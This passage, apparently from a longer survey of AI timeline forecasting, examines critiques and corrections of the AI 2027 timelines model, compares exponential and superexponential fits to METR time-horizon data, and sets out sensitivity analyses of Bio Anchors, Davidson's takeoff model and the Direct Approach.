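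| Gap (median estimate, in months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Larger and more complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. The same code gave a median date of 2028 with Lifland's inputs and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The first method put Lifland's median at August 2027, but he gave it less weight than this one.

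### What titotal found in the code

titotal read the original code, which was about 300 lines long, and found that parts of the published case had no connection to the simulation, including the RE-Bench forecast. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and predicted that AI would reach a score of 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation never used the curve. It used date ranges that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered by hand, which were September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Re-running the code would therefore have reproduced the published dates even if the RE-Bench scores had been changed.

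At first, titotal also wrote that the write-up left these date ranges out, but withdrew the claim after finding them in a table. titotal still objected that readers would assume the dates came from the curve. In its late-2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that this had been unclear and edited the text. It also pointed out that the two forecasters had listed different dates, which one curve could not have produced, and defended adjusting a trend by judgment.

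The curve depended on Lifland and Jurkovic's guess that scores would level off at around 2.0. When titotal fitted the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already almost levelled off, implying that AI would never reach 1.5. Nobody in the dispute believed that result. The scores available in early 2025 were not enough to determine the ceiling.

The second problem was a widely shared graph of time horizons rising steeply towards March 2027. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and the published code could not have produced the graph. Lifland confirmed to titotal that it was only meant to give a rough idea of the model. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story, had called the graph AI 2027's prediction, and Daniel Kokotajlo had said that new METR results were consistent with it, while warning that it was far too early to tell.

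Much later, the team found that the graph also had a bug. Its formula made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. The resulting curve was unusually high in 2025 compared with the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The team apologised, but argued that the mistake had weakened its own case, since METR's new results would have looked even better against the model's real, lower path. That may be true, but comparing those results with the graph still didn't test the model.

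The third problem changed the forecast itself. To check the model's values for past years, titotal ran it backwards. The model put uplift in 2022 at about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down. But Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

The error was in how the code filled in uplift between its starting value and its final one. Lifland says he meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which is the actual speedup. The code interpolated the whole number. If p is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the two formulas in his median case are:

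- Coded: uplift = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^p
- Intended: uplift = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^p

| Progress towards a superhuman coder | Coded uplift | Intended uplift |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (before the start date) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Both formulas give the right values at the start and end, so checking those points would not have revealed the problem. In between, the code made research far too fast. The intended formula never falls below 1, no matter how far back it is run. titotal saw the result as a sign that the equation was unjustified, while the *Response* called it a coding mistake. The original code supports Lifland's account, because it stored the uplift inputs with 1 already subtracted.

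Neither of the usual reproducibility tests would have revealed this mistake. Running the original code reproduces it. Writing new code from the description might well have reproduced it too, because the write-up said only that the pace of progress rises exponentially between its initial and final values, which fits the faulty formula at least as well as the intended one. titotal found the mistake by comparing the model's output with what its authors already believed about the past.

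### How far the corrections moved the date

Fixing the interpolation alone moved Lifland's median from the first method nine months later. Other changes had already moved it further. In May 2025, following suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland revised several parts of the model:

| Version of the time horizon extension model | Lifland's median |
|---|---|
| Original, April 2025 | August 2027 |
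| Revised, May 2025 | February 2029 |
| Revised, with the interpolation fixed | November 2029 |

The largest revision added 13 months by better accounting for diminishing returns to research, assuming that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. Making superexponential growth less likely at short time horizons and more likely at long ones added another five months. Lifland estimated the effect of each change separately. These estimates add up to 21 months, but the median moved by only 18. He attributed the difference to simulation noise, though interactions between the changes could also cause it.

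In total, the median moved by 27 months, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These shifts are too large to be random variation, since the standard error is about a month for the median and less than a percentage point for the probability. Fixing the interpolation mistake accounted for only nine of the 27 months. Most of the rest came from Lifland changing his mind about how to model research, which is a question of robustness. Correcting only the interpolation and keeping the original assumptions would have given a median of about May 2028.

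The *Response* calls corrections of this size normal in a young field. One of its examples is an earlier model by Tom Davidson, which influenced AI 2027. The team thinks some of Davidson's inputs were badly wrong, and that correcting them would move his median from around 2040 to around 2030. If so, errors in these models can be larger than AI 2027's and can make forecasts too early or too late.

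### Whether to publish a flawed model

The team's main argument for publishing is that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines whether or not anyone has a good model. Lifland's example is law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that advanced AI is far away. The *Response* argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. A published model also shows readers where a forecast came from, lets others improve it, and gives intermediate values that people can check before the final date.

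titotal, who works in computational physics, expects a model to have a strong conceptual basis or a good match with existing data before anyone relies on it, and thinks this one had neither. Toy models are fine as an exercise, in titotal's view. The objection is to "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". titotal declined to offer another forecast, arguing that precise yearly numbers would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

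Lifland agrees with that advice but thinks it is hard to follow without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean treating every year of the next thousand as equally likely, or giving some weight to AI company staff who expect advanced AI within a few years, and these lead to very different plans. This is a good argument for using probabilities but a weaker one for using this particular model, because a rough range of dates would be enough for many decisions, and a simulation with an unnoticed nine-month error may not improve on that.

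The model's history gives both sides some support. Because the code was public, two outsiders found problems that the team had missed, and one of them prompted major changes within about five weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, argues that people get criticism this thorough by posting a wrong answer at length. But almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, before titotal's critique appeared. The team replies that the story went viral and the timelines model did not. It also points out that the website called the forecasting task "impossible", and that Lifland's personal estimate had always been later than his models' estimates. The timelines page had no comparable warning until December 2025, when the team added that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

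Even a team determined to publish early could have avoided some of the damage, because two of the fixes didn't require better evidence about AI. The *Response* admits that nobody had run the model backwards before release, and that doing so would have exposed the interpolation bug. Lifland had also planned to replace the graph with real output from the simulation, but he ran out of time.

### What outsiders need to check a forecast

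These two cases show what forecasters should release. Besiroglu and colleagues needed the original data in a table and the fitted values without rounding. To check AI 2027, titotal needed the code behind every published graph and a clear statement of which inputs came from data and which from judgment. A fixed random seed and start date would let anyone reproduce the exact figures. Older versions of the code would help readers see whether a median moved because the forecaster fixed a mistake or changed an assumption.

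Outsiders can check even a guess if the forecaster writes down how they made it. Lifland's 80% interval for the feedback gap was 0.8 to 45 months. He started with 1 to 18 months for the effect of one kind of feedback, then multiplied by "2 to 10" because he thought this was 5 to 50% of the full problem. He then multiplied by 10 to 50%, because AI would already have solved much of the problem by that stage, and got the final range from OpenAI's o3-mini. If each of these is an independent 80% interval for a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is bell-shaped), the result should be about 0.7 to 27 months. But 5 to 50% of a problem implies multiplying by 2 to 20, and with that range the calculation gives exactly 0.8 to 45. The slip was in the write-up, and the model used the number his reasoning implied. Recalculating the interval can't show whether that reasoning is right about AI.

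*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to replicate their results. Its experiments showed that different choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and it includes a checklist of what to report.

Public data and code still need someone to check them. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of independent validation of influential models one of the field's main weaknesses. They recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies give these models the hostile scrutiny that climate and economic models receive. AI 2027 had no such institution checking it. It offered to pay for useful criticism, and titotal, who had done the work in spare time, and Johnson each received $500.

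## Choosing a growth curve when several fit the data

Even with clean data and working code, a forecaster has to decide which curve to extend. METR's time horizons fit both steady doubling and doublings that keep getting faster (superexponential growth), but the two curves lead to very different dates within a few years. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI 2027 model's simpler method, with every input at its median, gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under steady doubling.

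### Deriving the two curves

Let H₀ be the horizon today and T the time that the next doubling takes. Under exponential growth every doubling takes T, so n doublings take nT. In the superexponential version, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, and the total is a geometric series:

T + dT + d²T + … + dⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds T ÷ (1 − d). Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of it. H₀ does not appear in the expression, so the date when this happens does not depend on the starting horizon.

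With the AI 2027 model's values, T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the formula accounts for the 37 months that Lifland's target of 10 working years takes before any speedup from AI research. The target is about 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings from the 15-minute start, and 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) ÷ 0.1 = 37. The horizon becomes infinite only 8 months later, at 45. Other values of d and other targets give:

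| d | Months to 1 working month | Months to 10 working years | Months to 1,000 working years | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 52 | 109 | 186 | never |
| 1 (exponential) | 42 | 73 | 103 | never |
| 0.95 | 34 | 51 | 62 | 90 |
| 0.92 | 31 | 42 | 48 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 37 | 41 | 45 |

The target matters much less when d is low. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 working years adds 30 months under steady doubling but only 4 months with d = 0.9.

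Solving the series for n gives the horizon at any time t:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − t ÷ t*)^(−k), where t* = T ÷ (1 − d) and k = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ d)

For d = 0.9, k is about 6.6. After t*, the formula no longer gives meaningful horizons. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was the complex number −2542 − 11372i. A forecaster can still use the curve as an approximation up to some finite target, as titotal accepts, but then needs a reason to prefer it to other curves that bend upwards.

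### Two curves through the same points

To show how little the data constrain the choice, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 points. Each has three adjustable numbers. One is the curve above, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.3855 years and d of about 0.916. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", has a squared term in the exponent: 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²), with t in years. The difference in fit was negligible. These are the horizons that the two sets of fitted numbers imply:

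| Years from the start of the forecast | Each doubling 8.4% shorter | Squared term in the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 1 hour 6 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 4 working months | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 working years | 1.2 working months |
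| 4.6 | infinite | 4 working months |

The two curves stay within about 14% of each other across six years of historical data, but they differ by a factor of 25 three years into the forecast. Before 2030, one curve reaches infinity, while the other has reached a few months.

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's January 2026 release with a statistical model that estimates task difficulty and AI ability together. Four shapes of growth (linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating) still fitted equally well. Moss then estimated when the horizon would reach 125 years, Lifland's median requirement for fully automated coding. The 95% interval was June 2031 to October 2033 for the linear trend (steady doubling) and July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. Each interval assumes its curve is right, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve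 to use.

Both of titotal's curves are superexponential, but only the constant-d curve becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains why forecasters often overlook superexponential curves that stay finite. Economists usually model the speed of growth as proportional to A^r, where A is the level reached so far, and every superexponential curve in that family (r above 1) reaches infinity at a definite date. The constant-d curve belongs to this family, with r of about 1.15 when d is 0.9. Ord gives two examples of superexponential growth that stays finite. In one, the speed is proportional to A × log A. In the other, a quantity grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. It grows as e^(0.05t²), which is the same type of curve as quadexp.

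Rising growth rates therefore do not show that an infinite horizon is coming. titotal thinks METR was right to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential to so few points. The AI Futures Project liked the demonstration but thinks other arguments favour one curve over the rest.

### Arguments about an infinite horizon

One argument against steady doubling is that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. Kwa and colleagues made the same point in METR's original paper, writing that the trend would have "an asymptote at the date of AGI deployment". The argument assumes that people are not near the limit of coding ability.

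Many people find an infinite horizon absurd because they think some problem will always be too hard. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes much of the disagreement to two meanings of task length. If length measures intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, there will always be a harder task. If it measures how long people take, an infinite horizon means only that the AI can do any task people can do, however long it takes them.

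METR's 80% horizon would be infinite in this sense if success rates rose with task length, or if they fell but levelled off above 80%. It would be finite, though perhaps huge, if success rates eventually dropped below 80%. Lifland thinks this last case is the least likely, and supports this by imagining human coders who work 100 times faster than normal. Such a coder could make 100 attempts at a long task in the time allowed. If one normal attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of 100 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is above 80% whenever p is at least 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the coder can recognise a success.

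A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that an AI can be superhuman with a finite horizon. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does about 10 years of it, so an AI with a longer reliable horizon can already do more than any one person. Chess engines passed human players long ago and have kept improving at a steady rate, but their ratings are still finite. The commenter expected horizons to grow the same way, to 100 years and then 1,000, without ever becoming infinite.

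In reply, the group pointed to a toy model in which performance on a task rises in a straight line with the time spent on it. An AI starts ahead because it knows more, but a person gains more from each extra hour. The horizon is the point at which the person catches up:

horizon = the AI's head start ÷ the person's advantage per hour

Suppose the AI's head start is 10 points and the person's advantage falls from 0.4 points an hour to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and then 0. The horizon rises from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity, although the AI improved by the same amount each time. The commenter doubted that the lines are straight, because AI systems usually gain less and less from extra computation and then stop improving, and people probably do too if they work on one problem for long enough.

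The toy model shows how a horizon can become infinite while everything else stays finite. Ord compares METR's measure to a machine's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when the failure rate reaches zero. An AI with an infinite horizon might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and other systems might do the same tasks far more cheaply. In Ord's view, an infinite METR horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. An infinite 80% horizon would not require even that, since a success rate above 80% at every task length would be enough.

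The horizon in the argument also differs from the one METR publishes. The AI Futures Project counts a success only if the AI is as fast as a typical human on the project and uses no more than a proportionate share of the project's computing power. METR has no such requirement, though the group thinks its data are roughly consistent with one. METR's logistic formula also makes the chance of success fall toward zero as tasks get longer, so it can't produce an infinite horizon unless the fitted slope falls to zero.

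The argument's greatest weakness is that it does not establish when the trend bends. A horizon could double at a steady rate up to 10 working years, then grow faster and still become infinite. The original AI 2027 write-up acknowledged that it was unclear how much the argument showed about the range being forecast. The *Response* says growth could conceivably stay near-exponential until shortly before the end, but expects the bend to show earlier. The argument therefore supports a d below 1 at some point, but gives no particular reason to use 0.9 from 15 minutes onwards.

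### Whether long tasks get easier to double

A second argument, which does concern the path, is that later doublings of the horizon should take less progress than early ones. Getting from a 1-minute to a 2-minute horizon mostly takes specialised knowledge, while getting from 1,000 to 2,000 years mostly takes planning, breaking a job into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Long projects use those skills repeatedly and at every level, so an AI that improves at them on one long task should also improve at most other long tasks.

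titotal doubts this even for people, and doubts it more for language models, which depend on examples. An amateur can get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code. A one-year job takes someone with years of experience, and far less material exists to learn it from. titotal wanted evidence for the specific claim that each doubling is 10% easier, which implies that going from one to two months is about 60% as hard as going from one to two days.

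Lifland has since tried to quantify his intuition by estimating how hard different jumps would be, before working out what the estimates implied for d. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 hours with that from 1 to 4 weeks implied a d of about 0.93. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 weeks with that from 1 to 4 years implied about 0.7. If he is right, no constant d fits, because the curve should be close to exponential at first and much steeper once horizons reach weeks or months. He tried other formulas but found none as simple that matched better, so he kept a constant d, with a median of 0.92, for the new model. He rejected 0.7 because it fitted the past badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

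These estimates are weak evidence, as Lifland says himself. He based them on his own experience of coding projects, but was estimating how hard the jumps would be for AI, and what is hard for AI may differ from what is hard for people. The estimates do at least separate how much faster the doublings get from the horizon at which the change begins, whereas a single d merges the two.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

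Because its growth curve reaches infinity at a fixed date, the AI 2027 forecast produced a strange result when a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. titotal reported that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

The arithmetic is easy to check without the code. Fifteen nanoseconds is 36 doublings below 15 minutes. At 4.5 months each, those doublings should take more than 13 years. But with d = 0.9 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the 36 added doublings and the original 16 together take just under 45 months, only 8 months longer than the original 16 alone.

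The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. Both of their arguments link the speed of doubling to the AI's capability, and so to its horizon. A weaker AI would be further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower, so the curve should shift to the right. With d = 0.9, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

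This answers the objection for an AI that really is less capable, but not for an error in measurement. If all of METR's task times were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the observed doubling times and the date when the horizon becomes infinite unchanged. Anyone who varies the starting horizon in such a model therefore has to say whether the change represents weaker AI or a correction to the measurements. The original simulation modeled neither, because it fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and d at 0.9 in every superexponential run. Lifland has since given d a range.

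### How much d matters in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model applies d to effective compute instead of calendar time. If the first doubling of the horizon takes some number of tenfold increases in effective compute, the next takes d times that number. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa found that changing d alone could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The date could be later still, since the model allows values of d above 1.

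The range is wider than in the worked example partly because the AI Futures Project expects growth in the supply of computing power and researchers to slow. Under steady doubling, more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

People who set d to exactly 1 have reported different dates:

- Daniel Kokotajlo got 2034 with his own values for everything else, five years later than his usual result. He has also given the date as 2035.
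- A forum user who changed the setting on the model's public website got 2042.
- Kwa's 2049 is also for d = 1.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic about AI progress than Lifland, and they use different values for several inputs, so some disagreement is expected. But neither the 2042 figure nor the 2049 one came with a full list of the other settings, so readers can't reproduce these sensitivity results or tell what accounts for the seven years between them.

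The current doubling time can affect the forecast about as much as the choice of curve. In the AI Futures Project's write-up, Kokotajlo's forecast using steady doubling at the recent pace of about four months is 2030, within a year or so of his superexponential result. He is unsure that this combination is fair, because someone who believes in steady doubling may also interpret horizons differently and require a different horizon for automated coding.

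Kwa concludes that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine d, and would rather track uplift directly. Kokotajlo also thinks regular, high-quality measurements of coding uplift would give a better trend to extrapolate.

### Data that could separate the curves

METR could test the constant-d curve by checking whether the doubling time shrinks, since it stays constant under exponential growth. On the constant-d curve, a doubling time that starts at T months falls linearly to T − (1 − d)t after t months, eventually reaching zero. With d = 0.9, it shortens by 0.1 months each month, so a doubling time of 4.5 months would fall to 2.5 months after 20 months.

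The average doubling time over the whole period can't distinguish the d = 0.9 curve from an exponential. In its first 20 months, the d = 0.9 curve doubles 5.6 times, or once every 3.6 months on average. This matches the recent pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, and an exponential with a 3.6-month doubling time would have given the same total. Halfway through, the two curves differ by a factor of only 1.3. No single model could reveal that difference, since reasonable choices of analysis changed the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of 1.5. Yet 20 months after the period ends, the curves would be almost ten doublings apart. Distinguishing them early requires measuring many models on the same tasks throughout and estimating a separate doubling time for each part of the period.

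Even a clear fall in the doubling time would have more than one explanation. METR's trend sped up in 2024, but at the end of 2025 Kokotajlo doubted that this was the start of a superexponential curve. Other benchmarks had also sped up, including some that nobody expected to be superexponential. AI companies had also begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate once it makes up most of their training. *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The pace METR reported in November 2026 does not show this slowdown yet.

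Comparing the horizon with a broader measure of ability would help separate these explanations. Lifland expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to rise by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If companies are spending more, or AI is speeding up research, the index and the horizon should both accelerate. If the horizon gets easier to double as it grows, each doubling should also come with a smaller rise in the index than the last.

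Success rates at each task length test the argument about infinite horizons more directly. If the argument is right, success rates should fall less steeply with task length in newer models, and eventually level off. METR's data show little sign of this so far, since the version with one slope shared by all models predicted best in Barry's tests. Horizons could also jump suddenly if difficulty levels off beyond the current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian say that checks based on METR's straight-line assumption would not detect this, but that their plot of estimated difficulty against human time would.

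Forecasters can use such data to compare curves only over the range that METR measures. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future path, so measurements over a finite period can't confirm it or rule it out unless the forecaster assumes a functional form. A forecast of automated coding doesn't need to establish whether growth reaches infinity, because its target is a finite horizon. But METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and a target of 10 working years is more than nine doublings beyond that. Longer tasks cost more to build and to time, and Kokotajlo worries that METR will have nearly given up measuring horizons by 2027, before anyone can tell whether they are still doubling steadily.

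## Varying the inputs to compute-based forecasts

Compute-based forecasts do not need a trend in test results. They estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, then ask when developers will be able to afford that much. In its simplest form, the calculation is a division:

years to wait = factors of ten still needed ÷ factors of ten gained per year

Both numbers are very uncertain, so it matters how far the answer moves when either one changes.

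### One input at a time, or several together

Suppose developers need 10¹² times as much effective compute as they have now, and their supply grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 factors of ten. They will wait 30 years. But perhaps 10⁶ times as much would be enough, or perhaps the supply grows 16-fold a year, which is 1.2 factors of ten:

| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 factors of ten needed | 30 years | 10 years |
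| 6 factors of ten needed | 15 years | 5 years |

The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis changes one input, records the result, and restores that input before changing the next. Here the smaller requirement brings the forecast arrival of AI forward by 15 years, and the faster growth by 20. Changing both at once brings it forward by 25 years, not by the sum of 35, which would put AI's arrival five years before the forecast began. The two effects don't simply add up because each factor of ten takes 2.5 years under slow growth but only 10 months under fast growth. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and one-at-a-time testing misses it because it never changes both inputs together.

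Varying one input at a time can also miss an input's effect entirely. Epoch AI's review included a model of copying a human brain in software, in which the forecast date depends on the slowest of several ingredients, including computer hardware and brain scanning. Suppose hardware is due in 2050 and scanning in 2060, so the forecast is 2060. Moving only hardware to 2040 leaves the forecast unchanged, while moving only scanning to 2040 brings it forward to 2050. Moving both brings it forward to 2040.

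Variance-based methods measure how much of the whole spread comes from each input. If the four cells in the table are equally likely, the average wait is 15 years and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 87.5. To find the share due to growth, average over the two requirements: the wait is 22.5 years with slow growth and 7.5 with fast growth. The variance of those two averages is 56.25, or 64% of the total. The same calculation gives the requirement 29%, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 7%. In general, the share for an input X in a model with output Y is:

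first-order share = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

A second measure, the *total effect*, also includes every interaction that involves the input. It is 71% for growth and 36% for the requirement. For models with many inputs, analysts estimate these shares from thousands of Monte Carlo runs.

These shares all depend on the ranges the forecaster chose. If the forecaster had fixed growth at 0.4, growth's share would be zero, even if 0.4 was far from the true value.

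### Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 model forecasts *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It starts with the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training such an AI would take with 2020 algorithms. Cotra estimated this number using six biological comparisons, which range from 10²⁴ FLOP, the low estimate for what a brain performs in a lifetime, to 10⁵² FLOP, the high estimate for evolution. She combined them into a single distribution and put 10% of the weight on the possibility that all six were too low.

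The rest of the model describes how fast developers approach that requirement. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists Cotra's values for the period after 2025. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the comparison. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every 2.5 years, up to a cap of 1% of GDP. For each year, the model calculates how much computation a developer could afford and what share of the distribution falls below that amount. The result was 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's overall median was 2050.

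The compute requirement accounts for most of the spread in the forecast. Cotra's three rates multiply to between 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold growth a year, so covering the requirement's full range of 28 factors of ten would take more than 70 years. The requirement affects the median less, because the high and low comparisons roughly cancel out. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that keeping only the most plausible comparison, a human brain that can plan over hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates.

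Hadshar tested the other inputs by replacing them with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. Between 31 and 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question:

| | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
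| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough computation by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

Spending growth made the biggest difference, and the price of computation also mattered a lot. The comparison is rough because the tournament asked about the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. The superforecasters' spending forecasts were clearly too low, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, so the cost of the largest training run had probably passed their forecast for 2024 before the tournament closed.

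Cotra updated the model in August 2022 and moved her median to 2040, partly because of hardware. Newer chips were 2 to 3 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental prices she had assumed, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these changes give 6 to 13.5 times as much computation per dollar, which equals only about two to four years of progress at the growth rates above. Cotra had also relaxed her definition of transformative AI and become more confident that scaling up deep learning would reach it. Much of the ten-year shift therefore probably came from these two judgments.

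The largest known error was in an input that Cotra had treated as secondary. She assumed that algorithms became about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later put the figure at 200%, which means that efficiency triples each year. Alexander calculates that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Alexander estimates that human-level AI would take roughly 10¹² times as much effective compute. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in about 2032.

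Cotra acknowledged that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The blogger nostalgebraist used that admission to argue that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has examined closely. Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research objected that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation instead of ranges that change over time.

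Alexander suggests that ranges would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis to identify algorithmic progress as crucial. But this would have worked only if the range was wide enough. The evidence Cotra cited gave halving times of 13 to 36 months for the compute needed, while a threefold yearly gain in efficiency halves it every 7.6 months. A variance-based analysis over her range would have shown that algorithmic progress mattered, but would still have understated the probability of a date in the early 2030s.

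### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model compares the same two quantities but lets AI speed up its own development. According to its Open Philanthropy summary, the model simulates rising spending on training and research on software and hardware, and AI contributes more to this research as it automates more tasks. Davidson's median estimate of the training requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP, which he calls "pretty large" in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He also estimated that going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them would take a millionfold increase in effective compute.

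*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (John Crox, 2025) changes two inputs to update the model's date for AI that could automate the whole economy. It raises the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, using Epoch AI's data on training runs and algorithms. It also cuts the compute requirement to 2 × 10³² FLOP. To get this figure, Crox put the best AI systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, judged that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and added the rest of Davidson's gap.

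| Inputs | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original values | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The two changes interact as they did in the small example. Separately, they bring the forecast date forward by about 5 and 8 years, but together they bring it forward by about 11 rather than 13, so the contribution of each depends on which is changed first. Crox attributes about half of the shift to the growth figures, which is correct if growth changes first. If the requirement changes first, updating growth adds only 3 to 4 years, or about a third of the total. A forecaster who reports how much each revision moved a date should therefore give the order, or average over the possible orders.

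The growth figures come from measurements, but the lower requirement depends on Crox's judgment, and he calls it the more debatable change. The 2.5% estimate matters little within the range he considers likely. If the true share were 1%, the requirement would rise to about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which would delay the forecast by only four or five months at the new growth rate. The width of the gap matters more. Crox's aggressive scenario narrows the gap from 10⁶ to 10^4.5 and gives 2026, while his conservative one widens it to 10⁸, slows growth sharply and gives about 2036. His average across scenarios is 2030.

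Different inputs to Davidson's model can produce the same rate of software progress, so even an accurate measurement of that rate does not determine the inputs. The rate depends on how fast research effort grows and how much each doubling of effort improves software efficiency. To match a threefold yearly gain, Crox raised the growth of research effort to 2.4-fold a year and kept Davidson's value of 1.25 for the returns, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. He could have matched the same gain by keeping effort growth near Davidson's 18% a year and raising the returns to more than 6. Both versions fit the past equally well, but if AI doubled research effort, software would become 2.4 times as efficient in the first and more than 60 times as efficient in the second. Crox chose the first because other research by Epoch AI supports returns close to 1.25.

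### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used a scaling law instead of comparisons with the brain. They argued that if an expert cannot tell an AI's scientific papers from human ones, the AI must be about as good as people at producing them. But an AI could be superhuman at this and still be easy to recognise, so *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* presents the result as an upper limit on the computation required.

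The derivation uses the Chinchilla law, in which a perfect imitator of human text would reach the lowest possible loss, E. An imperfect model's excess loss, L − E, determines how much evidence each token gives to someone trying to tell the AI's text from a human's. A judge who starts with even odds and wants 90% certainty, or odds of 9 to 1, has to read roughly this many tokens:

k = φ × ln 9 ÷ (L − E)

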